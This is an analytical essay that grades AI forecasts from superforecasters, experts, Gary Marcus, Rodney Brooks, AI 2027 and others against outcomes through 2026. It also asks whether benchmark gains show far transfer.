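In October 2026 Todd, who is more bullish about AI than most forecasters, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though not by much. What they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

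Todd's forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

He thinks he went wrong partly because he didn't appreciate that low benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially. Suppose a score doubles every six months and has just risen from 5% to 10%. Someone who expects it to gain another five points every six months will predict 20% in a year, but the actual score will be 40%.

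The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

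Progress was unusually fast during these 18 months, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have looked good, whether or not their reasons were sound. Todd also focused on forecasts that he and a panel he belongs to had made. A longer record that includes questions on other subjects gives a better idea of who forecasts well in general.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

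| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had thought this unlikely, but they gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes favors the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the outcomes weren't independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so a group that misjudged this would do badly on every one.

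Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters were closer on hydrogen because of the same caution that had made their AI forecasts less accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

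These results don't show whom to trust about AGI, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. One question in the tournament directly concerns AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

### Gary Marcus's predictions

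Marcus has published more dated predictions than most skeptics, in *Review of past predictions* and similar posts. He judged that his seven main predictions for 2024 had held, with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. They included no great advance beyond GPT-4 and no robust solution to hallucinations. He had also doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, and admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He then made 25 predictions for 2025, and a year later he counted 16 of the 17 in which he had high confidence as correct.

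That is a high score, but in many of the 17 Marcus predicted that things would stay as they were. For example, models would still make reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits would go on, and the United States would still have little AI regulation. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, from an annual review of the field, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, a success rate of 48% if partial hits don't count. Its writers aren't necessarily worse forecasters than Marcus, because they were answering different questions and trying to name new developments.

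Marcus had low confidence in the prediction that came closest to the transfer argument. He suggested that new models in 2025 might be good at tasks for which developers could generate high-quality artificial data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks. This is almost exactly what we would expect if models learned the tasks their training data covered but didn't transfer that knowledge to very different domains. However, he named no domains and didn't say how much improvement would count as slight. The largest advances did come in mathematics and programming, where such data is easy to make, but in some experiments, models trained on mathematics alone also improved in science.

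Marcus's clearest failed forecast was also about mathematics. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the coming advances in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, made a similar mistake but admitted it sooner. In 2025 he bet that AI would not write a paper good enough for a prestigious mathematics journal, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded.

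For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that people would remember 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble. The robot prediction still looks sound, since a 2026 index of robot abilities found most real-robot tasks unsolved. The bubble prediction is harder to judge because it concerns what investors think, and they can lose confidence in a company even while its sales are growing. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, more than the $90 billion that superforecasters had expected by December.

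Other predictions run to 2029. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* includes the prediction that specialized models will still beat general chatbots in many domains, including board games, protein folding and navigation. Even if this comes true, it would be only modest evidence against transfer, because a general model might learn a great deal about proteins from its other training and still lose to a system built only for proteins.

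### The bet with Miles Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
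- write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
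- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks $2,000. A bettor in Brundage's position who cared only about the money would need to be at least 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%, sure of winning. But both men promised to donate their own sums whatever happens, so the winner gains the right to choose where the $22,000 goes. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

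The bet is still open. Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, so at least one of the prize-caliber books, screenplays or discoveries has to succeed. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may be his best candidate, since Anthropic reported that its model found the central algorithm without human input, but the judges would have to decide whether a result in theoretical computer science is "Nobel-caliber". AI systems have learned the small games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, but the bet requires "almost any new video game", which covers far more than turn-based puzzles on a grid. For the proofs, a system must convert 20 papers from different areas without a single failure. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and he later said that he had been right.

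Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Their terms rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task. A developer could use that allowance for practice on each task, so a win for Brundage would be better evidence of breadth than of far transfer. The terms also leave out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, where transfer from text is most doubtful.

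### Did OpenAI delay AGI?

In June 2024 Chollet said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like five to 10 years", as Benzinga reported. People often quote this remark, his best known about the pace of research, as a forecast, but it describes a delay he thought OpenAI had already caused. He argued that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about language models had drawn resources away from other ideas. In the same conversation he doubted language models alone would lead to AGI, according to New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024).

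Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not done these things, so the remark can't be scored. If AGI arrives in 2032, Chollet's figures would imply that it could have arrived between 2022 and 2027 without OpenAI's influence, which is hard to believe. A delay of that length is more plausible if AGI takes until 2060 and needs a different method. Chollet brought his forecast forward after GPT-6 Astra's results, so his remark now fits his other views less well than it did in 2024.

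His complaint about secrecy has held up better. Outsiders still can't find out how Astra was trained, which is one reason they can't tell whether it transfers knowledge or was trained on similar games.

### Driverless cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has graded his own predictions every year since 2018. He also keeps a list of 20 forecasts that major executives made about self-driving cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that the deadlines for 18 had passed and none had come true.

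Brooks made a mistake in the other direction. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. By the start of 2025, he wrote, Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one. He doesn't fully concede the point because people still advise the cars remotely. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked busy intersections. Waymo said its cars treat such lights as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this, and that these requests had piled up.

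Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast fails only if the event comes early, so it remains correct even if the event never happens. This makes it easier for a skeptic to build a good record. Brooks holds himself to a stricter standard and says he was too optimistic overall. For example, he had expected conversational assistants with long-term memory to be in use in 2025, but he judged that language models still lacked the lasting memory and continual updating such assistants would need.

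### AGI and jobs

In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, but that date passed without such a system. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus described how he had offered to bet against the forecast and an investor had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had made a similar offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, a reply to an earlier Musk prediction about AGI.

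Claims that AGI is already here are harder to score. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang made this claim about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Neither announcement can be right or wrong without a definition of AGI.

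Optimists have done worst on the effects of AI on work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August. Only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures were Musk's forecast, Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so this is not a fair sample of what optimists believed.

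In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes an agent that tried for 14 minutes to choose an item from a drop-down menu and failed. Marcus told Newport that language models would never deliver what the companies had promised. He was right about 2025, but his prediction of "never" looks less certain now that GPT-6 Astra has scored 72.6% on a test of computer tasks.

Forecasts about money, by contrast, were too low. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that described a very rapid path to superhuman AI, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. As he and most other forecasters had expected, large effects on economic output and employment had not appeared. Skeptics of the business also did badly. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu,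 in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, found that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron's error is not evidence about whether AI transfers knowledge across domains, since most of Meta's money comes from advertising.

The scenario's other predictions were somewhat too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a change forecast to take 12 months would take 16. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

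### Do these results test transfer?

Most of the forecasting questions with clear answers concern benchmarks, and benchmark scores can rise with or without transfer. With enough effort, developers could have raised FrontierMath scores to 94% whether their models have one general ability or many separately trained skills, so the result barely favors either explanation. The optimists' better record on benchmarks is a reason to expect fast progress and supports the case for reaching AGI through training coverage, but it provides little evidence about far transfer.

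In March 2025 Todd predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. This counts against the idea that current methods were about to stall. A skeptic can accept this and still say that the gains come from wider training.

One of Todd's mistakes is more informative. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. Models crossed that gap within about a year, which suggests either that skill at solving such problems carried over to research or that developers found a way to train for research directly. Even if the skill did carry over, both activities are mathematics, so this would be fairly near transfer.

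Skeptics can point out that the forecast of an Olympiad medal came true on time, while the forecast of digital workers did not. If skill at contests carried over easily to office work, the two forecasts should have done about equally well. But whether employers use agents also depends on price, legal risk and old software, any of which can make a forecast about jobs fail. A better test would be to have forecasters predict the result of a transfer experiment, such as how many points a model will gain in law if its developer adds only chemistry to its training.

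### Moving standards and training for the test

Optimists complain that skeptics invent a harder test whenever AI passes the old one. Skeptics answer that developers train for each test once it is public, so passing it is weaker evidence than it would have been at the start. Both complaints can be true of the same test.

The evidence that skeptics have moved the standard is mixed. Chollet has replaced his puzzles three times or is about to, but ARC Prize said before any model succeeded at ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and Chollet changed his forecast when the scores rose. Marcus and Brundage took their tasks from lists that Marcus had published earlier, and dropping the physical ones made the bet easier for the optimist. Critics move the standard if they treat a failure as important evidence and then dismiss a success on the same test, but not if they write down the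 criterion in advance, become less skeptical when a system meets it, and then propose another test.

Optimists also change standards, usually by lowering them. Brooks points out that "self-driving" once meant a car that needed no human help, but people now use it for taxis with remote staff. He expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to loosen in the same way and eventually include machines with wheels and three arms.

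The charge against developers is easier to test. Suppose a model scores 95% on a public benchmark. An independent group then writes new tasks that require the same skills and are equally hard for people, and keeps them secret until the developer has finished training. A score near 90% on the new tasks would suggest a general skill, while 40% would suggest that the developer had trained for the original benchmark. To test far transfer, the group would also need tasks that look very different but that the same knowledge should help with.

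A low score on a new benchmark isn't enough to prove the charge, because designers often discard tasks that current models can do. Even a model with excellent transfer would then start near zero. To avoid this, designers would have to choose tasks by how well people do on them, without checking how models do. ARC Prize could try this with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, using models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose training ended before the test came out.
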